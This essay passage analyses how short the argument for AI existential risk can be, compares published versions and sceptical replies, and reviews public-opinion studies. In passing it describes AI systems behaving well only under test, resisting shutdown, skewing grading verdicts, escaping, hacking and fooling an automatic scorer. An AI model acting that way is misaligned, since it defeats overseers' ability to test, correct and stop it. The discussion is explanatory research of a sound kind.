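In a separate note on his essay, Linch (2026) lists six faults in earlier introductions. He says these introductions contain unnecessary details, overly complex analogies and too much jargon, and that they sound like science fiction. He also says they often discuss how they differ from other people's arguments, and that they spend a lot of time on insider debates, which looks like "shadow-boxing" to anyone who hasn't followed those debates.

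Correcting some of these faults, such as extraneous details, insider debates and remarks about other writers, shortens the text, but replacing a term such as "instrumental convergence" with an explanation makes it longer. Linch thinks that earlier writers may have had no alternative to science fiction, but that nobody needs it in 2026. That change is due more to new evidence than to better prose.

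Linch aimed for 1,000 to 1,200 words and wrote about 2,500. He admitted that he had included extraneous details because he couldn't make the essay entertaining without them, and that he had sometimes argued against imagined objections. He thinks an ideal essay would answer objections so subtly that readers wouldn't notice. He managed this for a few common objections, but said he lacked the skill to do it for all of them. More discipline might have halved the essay, but even his target was about fifteen times as long as his outline.

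The last of Linch's four steps, "This can all end very badly", is a conclusion that the first three don't establish. Later in the essay, he adds the missing premise that minds that want different things from us, and are better at getting what they want, will reshape the world to suit themselves. Adding his sentence on this would bring the outline to 101 words. But his summary at the end of the essay includes the premise and is only 61 words long. Better writing does shorten the argument here, though by then the reader has had a long explanation of what "goal-seeking" means.

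The first commenter on a forum copy of the essay suggested a simpler case, in which somebody tells an AI agent to make a deadly virus. Another reader asked whether the essay should add that a few people with obedient superhuman AI might treat everyone else badly. Linch replied that most readers already distrust technology executives with that much power, so he took the point as given. He also feared that adding it would lengthen the essay and drown out his other points.

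A third reader questioned the essay's description of a 2022 survey, in which the median AI researcher expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python functions until 2027. A commercial tool could already do this in 2021. Linch explained that he had left out the source because describing it properly would take more than a sentence and a link. The survey was real, but without the source the claim looked like a mistake.

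One commenter, who was writing a refutation of the case for AI doom, praised Linch's essay for concluding only that things "can" end badly. A weaker conclusion needs less support, so the essay is shorter than the book partly because it claims less.

### Premises that the other short versions leave out

*The Basic Case For Doom* has four premises: people will build superintelligence, it will pursue long-term goals, people won't be able to align it, and an unaligned one will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. Instrumental convergence appears only in the defence of the fourth premise, not in the outline itself. That defence also has to establish that the AI could win.

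The post gives the four premises probabilities of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to about 6%. The first covers only the next decade. Someone who split the fourth premise into wanting to kill everyone and being able to, and gave each part 70%, would get 4%. Merging premises to shorten the text can therefore raise the estimate, unless the writer adjusts the probabilities.

Commenters asked for definitions the post had left out. One wanted to know whether superintelligence meant a machine 10% smarter than a human or a hundred times smarter, and whether its goals would be its own or the ones people gave it. The same commenter objected that companies have every incentive to build AI that follows our goals. Another commenter thought the first two premises were the most doubtful, and gave superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky imagines less than a 10% chance in the next decade. Carlsmith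 spent about six pages on definitions, and these questions suggest that readers need some of them.

In *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, Reardon argues that anyone who considers nuclear weapons, bioweapons or climate change an existential risk should consider advanced AI one too, because human intelligence produced those dangers and AI would supply much more intelligence, much faster. At first this argument doesn't require the AI to have bad goals. But Reardon accepts that it depends on what human intelligence is, whether AI resembles it closely enough, and whether the weapons really came from intelligence, which he calls "three vast and complex topics". He also grants that AI might help defenders more than attackers.

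The conditional is short because it assumes the hardest part of the nuclear case, which is that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Many people already believe this and may accept the sentence at once. But a listener who thinks there would be survivors can reject it, and the speaker then has to argue about whether soot from the fires would cool the climate enough to kill everyone who lived through the blasts.

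Reardon's opening sentence avoids the question of what machines might want, but most of the post returns to it through a story about evolution, which selected only for persistence and produced self-interest and distrust. Training might produce the same traits in machines, and fast enough for people to miss it. Reardon compares this to watching all of evolution in a single lifetime, when a coffee break would be long enough to miss humanity's journey from the savannah to the internet.

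I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* quotes from an even simpler version by Scott Alexander. In his version, people don't really know yet how to give AI specific goals, AI is quickly getting smarter and may overtake us, and it may eventually replace us because our intelligence let us replace chimpanzees. This version relies on the comparison with chimpanzees without explaining why an AI with the wrong goals would replace people, so a listener who thinks people dominate because of their culture, or that people control how AI develops, can reject it immediately.

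### A year of cutting, and still 60,000 words

The book reached its length after extensive editing. In a comment on Soares's announcement, a minor contributor to the project wrote that Soares and his collaborators had spent the past year "relentlessly paring and grinding this text". Another early reader, a longtime follower of the subject, said the draft had for the first time connected the blind process of training to the strange motives that might result. The book became a bestseller, and some critical reviewers called it extremely readable.

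Several reviewers thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book left out steps. The review in The Argument lists three stated premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The review adds two premises that the book assumes but barely defends: nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without long-term goals, and waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer agreed with about half of the book but found it exasperating to have to "reconstruct half its argument".

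The same review shows that a good explanation can depend on the audience. To argue that a superintelligence would win, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a modern army fighting one from the 1800s. The reviewer, a parent, prefers to imagine five-year-olds plotting against their mother, unaware that details such as the superglue all over their hands will give them away. For parents, this comparison takes only a few sentences to make the premise that a superintelligence would win easy to believe, but it doesn't help with the premise about goals.

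Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, objects to a different omission. Earlier versions of Yudkowsky's case relied on fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI that is less capable than people to AI that is far more capable, but the book gives this idea only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on it. Collier thinks it does, because the book says humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and if AI improved gradually, people could learn from the earlier systems. Whether shortening this part was good editing or left a gap in the argument depends on which of them is right.

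According to Transformer's *Book Review*, the book moves too fast in some places and too slowly in others. It doesn't adequately explain chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out) or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but it spends five pages on nuclear reactors and the Chernobyl accident. A commenter replied that nobody can address everything in 233 pages and pointed to the online supplement. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the book covers the whole core argument and that the supplement is for readers with particular questions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a call for translators posted a few months before the book came out, yams (2025) expected the supplement to be 150,000 to 300,000 words long. That is up to five times the length of the book, so cutting the five pages on reactors and Chernobyl would make room for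 very little of it.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the book's conclusion in six words. A sympathetic *Book Review* on an online forum explains it as meaning that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques, everyone dies. The reviewer would add "probably". *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is sympathetic to something like this qualified claim but objects that the book often slides from it to the unqualified one, which requires extra steps that the reviewer finds dubious. The title is therefore a stronger claim than the qualified version and needs a longer argument.

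### When simplifying removes too much

Some people who explain AI risk to newcomers worry more about losing information than about length. One poster, made for the campaign group PauseAI, tried to distinguish narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do many. It showed a narrow AI learning chess by playing games, and an AGI inventing a chess AI and using it as a tool. One reader found this confusing and thought it made an AGI look like an AI that makes chess AIs. The short poster had left out the range of tasks, which is what distinguishes the two. A corrected version gave several examples of each kind and was longer.

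A similar problem affected a short summary of the chimpanzee argument, which was that an orangutan uses a stick to control juice, while humans control the orangutan. People who know the argument can see that this is about intelligence and power, but a newcomer may wonder why the juice matters. A clearer version, about as long, is that chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people can destroy their habitats or put them in zoos because people are more intelligent.

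Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also complained about missing information. One reviewer, who had looked forward to the book, expected a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and was disappointed (*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Collier considers the book more accessible than Yudkowsky's old blog posts but less coherent, and advises newcomers to read the posts, since "at least you'll be getting the real argument".

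### Four steps cut to two sentences

Linch's case can be cut to 26 words: "Companies are building AI that will be better than people at almost everything, and nobody can choose what it will want. This could end very badly." This version keeps the first step, half of the third and the conclusion. Each omitted part answered an objection that readers can now raise.

| What is missing | Objection that returns | A sentence that answers it |
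|---|---|---|
| The step about goal-seeking | It's a chatbot, and only answers questions. | Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world by themselves. |
| The contrast with ordinary software | The programmers can fix it. | Engineers train AI instead of writing its rules, so they can't look up a bad goal and delete it. |
| The difficulty of verifying behaviour | Test it before anyone uses it. | A clever system may notice a test and behave well until it ends. |
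| The premise missing from the four steps | Switch it off. | A system that wants something else, and is better than people at getting what it wants, will stop them from switching it off. |

The four answers add 68 words and bring the total to 94, more than Linch's original outline. They state the premises without supporting them. To make the first premise believable, Linch describes an AI that runs a whole factory, including the hiring and firing, and argues that a company would pay more for it than for an AI that only gives advice. He explains this at length because many people accept that AI will become superhuman but still picture a chatbot.

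Some audiences no longer need the first answer. The reviewer for The Argument asked an AI to modify a computer game, and it did so perfectly on the first try. People who use AI agents every day already know that AI can act without step-by-step instructions, though they may still doubt that it will have goals of its own. But using a well-behaved agent gives them no reason to drop the other three objections.

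### Whether the sceptical case is shorter

The objection "just switch it off" takes four words. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, raised it in 2016, asking whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn off the computers. By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one", takes three words.

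*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs both remarks as one argument with numbered premises. In this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and lose the ability to shut it down. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

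Swoboda and colleagues need more than a page to answer this. They argue that once a superintelligence exists, it could make money by trading, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would hurt everyone. Stopping it beforehand is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to act. They point out that AI models have gained abilities nobody predicted, and that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. (Uuk works for the institute.)

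Much of that answer follows from the definition of superintelligence, which includes being far better than people at planning and persuasion. A sceptic who doubts that anyone will build such a machine can accept the definition and still not be worried. Answering the four-word objection then also requires defending the first premise of the AI case, which makes the answer even longer.

A sceptic would also need more premises to defend the four words. Someone must notice the danger in time, have the authority to act, and know where all the copies are. Other people must tolerate the damage from shutting the system down and not start another one. Even with these premises, the argument establishes only that people will have chances to stop the system, and they might not use any of them.

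The sceptic has one advantage, because a single successful checkpoint is enough. But the checkpoints are unlikely to be independent. If they all depend on people recognising the danger, adding more doesn't help when people fail to recognise it.

Another popular objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues divide this into four claimed effects: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards future risks, and politicians legislating for those risks. For each effect they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it distracts anyone, so a one-sentence objection becomes twelve questions. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains that better than talk of extinction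 does. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. The objection could be right even if the risk of extinction were high, because it is about what people should pay attention to.

The third argument they rebuild is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, foolish or malicious, so guarding against those failings would be enough. The argument takes five numbered steps, and its short version hides a weakness. If building a superintelligence without enough care counts as a human failing, then so does every accident with any technology, and the argument gives no guidance on what to do.

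Swoboda and colleagues took these arguments from interviews and opinion pieces, so they are not the sceptics' best. The more careful sceptical cases, such as those by Thorstad and by Narayanan and Kapoor, are full-length papers and essays.

Sceptics can be brief when they only explain why they aren't convinced. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies to the book that an extraordinary claim "requires extraordinary evidence". This reply can be short because most readers already agree that whoever makes a strange claim has to prove it. One weak premise is then enough to reject the argument. But a sceptic who wants to show that superintelligence would be safe also has to predict how machines that don't exist yet will behave, and there is no reason to expect that case to be any shorter.

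### How much length better writing removes

Some of the length comes from poor exposition. Linch partly blamed his own style for missing his target, and his closing summary was better than his opening outline. The book could have used the space it gave to Chernobyl for premises that reviewers couldn't find. A good editor might halve a text like Linch's. MIRI, where Soares is president, also published *The Problem*, a free online introduction, because the book is long and costs money.

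The three posts are roughly 25 to 60 times shorter than the book, mostly because they reach weaker conclusions, answer fewer objections and leave the reader to fill in more of the argument, rather than because they are better written. All the main premises seem to fit into 60 to 100 words, but giving a reason or two for each takes at least about 1,000 words. None of these writers got below that without relying on an analogy or a fear the reader already had.

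Better writing can make a premise clear, but the reader still needs a reason to believe it. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* originally argued that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted it, he added a note about a new Anthropic report suggesting that AIs might be starting to want things. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. About 74% of their verdicts were positive when they were told that a negative verdict would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, compared with only 3% when they were told that a positive verdict would. The models seem to have tried to spare the author from punishment rather than grade accurately, though that is not a sinister goal. This experiment, not a clearer explanation, led the reviewer to qualify his main objection.

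## Which short messages change the public's mind

Readers' comments show where a short version of the AI case fails to persuade, but people who comment on blog posts about AI risk aren't typical of the public. Several groups have tested short messages on the general public. Some asked participants how probable a catastrophe was, some how persuasive the message was, and some whether it would make them act.

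A message can change how people rate an argument, what they believe or what they do, and these changes don't always occur together. Someone can admire an argument without believing its conclusion. Someone else can raise their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from 5% to 10% and do nothing about it. A person who has worried about AI for years may hear one more argument, keep the same estimate and finally write to a politician.

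### What a paragraph does to a probability

The most direct test is AI Impacts' 2024 *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again.

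In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the texts had no effect, and people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. People also gave much lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, perhaps because two of the buttons covered the range below 5% and made low answers seem normal.

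Ten of the texts were arguments for AI risk, and one was a control. AI Impacts introduced the control as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about AI helping to produce music. People found it the third most compelling text, yet it ranked third from the bottom for raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. So a high rating is weak evidence that an argument changed anyone's belief, at least in a quick online poll.

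The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human affairs getting out of control, for example because AI gives people access to catastrophic tools or makes events move too fast to manage. Arguments about a new species or a rival agent came next. This fits the earlier point that an argument about misuse can leave out the machine's motives. But each text had only about 45 readers in the largest round, so chance could explain much of this ranking.

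The clearest result came from the counterarguments, which were an incidental part of the design. In the first round, AI Impacts listed them under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. A commenter suggested printing a reply after each counterargument to see whether the original argument would regain its effect. Adding these replies would bring the short text closer in length to the long ones.

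### Headlines, and whether extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi used much larger samples in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three randomised experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

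The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. These effects are small, but because people were randomly assigned to headlines, they are the best evidence that a few sentences can change what people think AI might do. However, the question combined two different things by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem.

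Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, the objection that Swoboda and colleagues divided into twelve questions. They found little sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

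This answers part of the objection. Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people less concerned about other problems, but newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, and an experiment on individual readers can't show what newspapers or legislators would drop. The researchers also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, the closest any of these studies came to measuring action, but their article doesn't report the results.

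### Longer messages

An hour of talk and questions changes people's minds more than a paragraph does. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares talked for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

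Respondents' average p(doom), assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose between seven ranges and the median moved up by one. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and the other 54 gave the same answer.

Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among people who had heard a great deal, estimates rose by only 3 points. Inferential distance would predict this difference, because an argument adds more for someone who hasn't heard it before. The same difference would appear if newcomers were simply more willing to agree with a confident speaker.

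The study has no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of the matched group agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Still, the audience's estimates rose even though they heard counterarguments, unlike in the first round at AI Impacts. Soares was there to answer the counterarguments, while people who read a printed list of them get no reply.

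In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article built on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to choose an adult to run it. Afterwards, 52% counted as moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% as moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures look much larger than a rise of 1.3 points, but they are based on people's own reports of how their views had changed, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

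Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned a group of people before and after they read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading, the 97 people who passed a reading test saw AI's effect on society as worse and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the first change was real than if it wasn't, compared with 37 times for the second.

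The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, a question much closer to the case for catastrophe. A frightening text may therefore worsen someone's general opinion of AI without persuading them of any particular premise. However, the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a real change. They also changed the questions about safety testing, which could explain part of the apparent fall there.

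The rest of their 815 participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Half of these texts used human-sounding phrases such as "how they think", and the other half used plainer substitutes such as "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to what people believed. These texts weren't arguments that AI is dangerous, so a clearer word for "want" or "goal" might still help in an argument that depends on it. A fair test of whether bad exposition is to blame would compare how similar readers respond to a well-written and a badly written version of the same argument for AI catastrophe, but nobody has yet done this.

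### Experts and company heads as witnesses

The argument from expert opinion did worse than every other text AI Impacts tested, including the one about music, although campaigners have quoted experts ever since the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. One commenter's explanation was that readers who trusted the experts had a reason to lower their estimates. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, which is also the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers, but the median member of the public had already said 11%.

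If the commenter is right, people listened to the experts but found the 5% figure reassuring. An advocate who considers 5% shockingly high may not expect that. Repeating the test with a higher number, or with no number, would show whether the expert testimony itself was the problem.

The heads of AI companies are more unusual messengers because they sell the product they warn about. Listeners might find them more believable for that reason, since few people criticize their own product. But Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that calling AI immensely powerful and dangerous also supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies with investors even if it frightens customers.

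AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* takes this further with the example of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. It describes how she repeated the 2023 statement's wording in a speech that September, praised the voluntary rules American companies had helped design, and some months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. These events fit the theory that talk of extinction served the industry. They would also fit if von der Leyen believed the warning and separately worried about Europe's economy.

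Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78% thought AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and only 3% had a lot. But Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll the same month, only 26% thought the leaders were making their warnings as a marketing stunt. Many people therefore distrust the leaders but don't dismiss the warnings. They may think that even an untrustworthy person wouldn't invent this, or they may worry about AI for other reasons.

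### Replacing the witnesses with a case

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups that, more or less by luck, compared testimony with an actual event. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes these sessions, in which people turned a dial up or down as they listened so that researchers could see which parts of a script worked. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

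The July script argued that catastrophic risks deserved concern because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the break-in for the August groups. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now sounded plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

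We would expect this change if the case for AI catastrophe is long because evidence is missing. The writers added something that had happened, rather than an explanation of instrumental convergence or a better analogy, and it worked better than three famous names. The remaining objections were mostly about the remedy, and people who argue about how to regulate a danger have usually stopped disputing that it exists. One liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", some conservative men asked what would hold China back if the United States regulated itself, and conservatives in general mistrusted bureaucracy.

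The comparison is loose, however, because different people heard the two scripts and the story wasn't the only change. The August version also included an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or their scores. The script also covered several dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, so a participant could be persuaded without accepting that AI would act against humanity on its own.

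The short story also simplified the facts. Engagious describes it as a model escaping, hacking others and "engaging in deception". METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. A listener who hears only the short story may imagine a machine lying to its makers, which is more alarming and closer to the conclusion the speaker wants. Correcting that impression takes a few more sentences and would probably weaken the story somewhat.

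### Jobs and children

The message that best conveys the AI case may not be the one that moves people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages each time.

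Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk came last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. The researchers tried to keep the messages similar in length and weighted the sample by age, education, region, gender and vote.

The test made people choose between messages, so some had to rank last even if every message worked. It shows that people preferred the messages about jobs, but it can't show that the ones about extinction had no effect, because it had no comparison group that saw no message. Each theme also had only three messages, which is too few to represent it well. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which was neutral without it.

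Participants in the test chose the most compelling message, so it measured rated persuasiveness, the outcome on which the text about music did so well. It did not measure what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, although the researchers describe it that way. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce a lot of worry but little pressure on governments.

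Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. Their experiment didn't test these explanations, but a later paper tested something close to the last one. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about how a distant event would affect their own lives. In one story, a participant waits 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to American science funding. The paper's two experiments were about those cuts and a cyberattack on satellites, not AI risk.

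People who wrote for about six minutes felt closer to the problem than people who had read an expert's story about the same topic, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two experiments (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. On science funding, the difference between the writers and people who had written about something unrelated was within the margin of error. The researchers had changed their questions between the experiments, so better measurement may explain part of the gap between the two topics. But making a danger feel personal evidently doesn't guarantee a change in what people want done, as the response to *The Day After* also showed.

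In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject, as at the Harvard event. If the same is true of AI risk, a short message will have the most effect on people who have hardly thought about it, a group that shrinks every month.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to testing messages. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is more worried by organisations that survey the public to find what will turn it against AI. He cites a large British study in which messages about extinction mostly failed, those about warfare and the environment did better, and those about jobs and children motivated people to act.

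Ng is right that a message's popularity isn't evidence of whether it is true. A message about children also has a different conclusion from the case for AI catastrophe, so it isn't a shorter version of that case. Most parents already accept its premises. A campaigner can honestly believe both conclusions and lead with the popular one, but people who join because they worry about teenagers using chatbots haven't agreed to anything about superintelligence, and they may leave once the chatbots are fixed.

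### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

Some of the best evidence about what a conclusion without its argument leaves unanswered comes from people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted opponents' reasons in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Some people gave more than one reason.

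| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | What a reply would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | That AI deserves a place beside them |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | The whole case |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | That waiting is risky |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | That AI may seek power and resist correction |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | That the benefits don't remove the danger |
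| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | That it needs no feelings or consciousness |
| It's science fiction | 2.9% | That some of it has happened |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | That software can act through people and machines |

The most common objection was that other problems are more serious, which has little to do with how AI works. Many people named pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war let the Center leave every premise out of its sentence, but it also gave readers something to disagree with. Among younger people, 43% said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older people.

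Few people raised the objections that take up much of the long texts, about control and about what machines could do. Writers may be spending their pages on the wrong things, but these answers don't establish that, because nobody had given these people an argument with premises to attack, and people are often poor judges of why they believe something. "AI isn't a threat yet" also rests on several unstated premises, such as that people will notice the threat in time and be able to respond. A writer who answered it would soon be discussing warning shots, as Carlsmith does.

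The survey dates from 2023, before AI agents had broken into anyone's computers. "Not yet" and "science fiction" are probably harder to say now.

### A public that already worries

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans already thought AI might be dangerous. In the Politico poll that Landymore reports, about two thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% of all adults very concerned. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted development slowed but not stopped.

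Insiders had issued warnings about AI just before these polls. In September a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. We can't tell from the polls whether these warnings caused the results, because most of the questions have no earlier reading for comparison. One exception is a question in Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, in which 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had hardly changed since March, although the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings both came in between.

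YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw AI improve and heard louder warnings during those years. The difference fits the July focus groups, where company heads persuaded only liberals, but liberals may also have become more worried because a Republican president was promoting the industry.

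There is some reason to doubt the exact percentages. Three surveys in 2023 and 2024 used the same wording of the Center for AI Safety's sentence. In one, 59% of Americans agreed with it, as did 70% of voters in another and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in the third. Different samples explain part of the spread, but an 11-point gap between two national polls in the same year suggests that many people don't hold a firm view.

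### When people agree but rank the issue low

People can agree in a survey that something is dangerous without giving up anything else. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement and the call for a pause, until they rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Searching takes more effort than ticking a box, so this is modest evidence that those stories made people want something done when the warnings about extinction hadn't.

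That ranking is more than a year old, and AI has become a bigger political subject since. But people who worry about AI are often worried about something other than it harming humanity by itself. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October 2026 about 8 in 10 Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73% the year before. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves.

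For some policies, none of this matters much. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Participants in the Engagious focus groups supported all six proposed policies, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation". A campaigner for a law on incident reports can describe it in a sentence without mentioning superintelligence.

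Such a listener lacks a reason to act this week. A short message can supply one by naming a bill, a vote or a person to call. This is much easier to do briefly than the task Linch and Yudkowsky set themselves. The studies measured changed estimates and preferred messages, but none checked whether participants went on to call their representative.

To reach more people, safety groups have started paying popular online creators, after a decade in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow that got 1.8 million views, roughly 20,000 times the matched audience at Harvard. If newcomers are the people most likely to change their minds, this may be money well spent, though the view count doesn't measure how many viewers agreed.

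Short messages win less support for policies that would require people to give up a lot. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30% of people said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause, with agreement from 58% of Kamala Harris voters and 44% of Donald Trump voters. A pause would mean giving up medicines, profits and perhaps a lead over China. People who fear misuse can reasonably ask for tighter rules on users instead. To prefer a pause, they would need some reason to think that the systems themselves might be the problem and that nobody could fix it while development continued. Giving them that reason requires the premises about goals and power that the short message left out.

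Support without those premises may also be easy to lose, because someone who has heard only that AI could end humanity has no answer ready for "just switch it off". The people at AI Impacts who read an argument together with its counterarguments mostly became less worried, and well-funded opponents will offer counterarguments to any serious proposal for a pause.

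## What changes experts' minds

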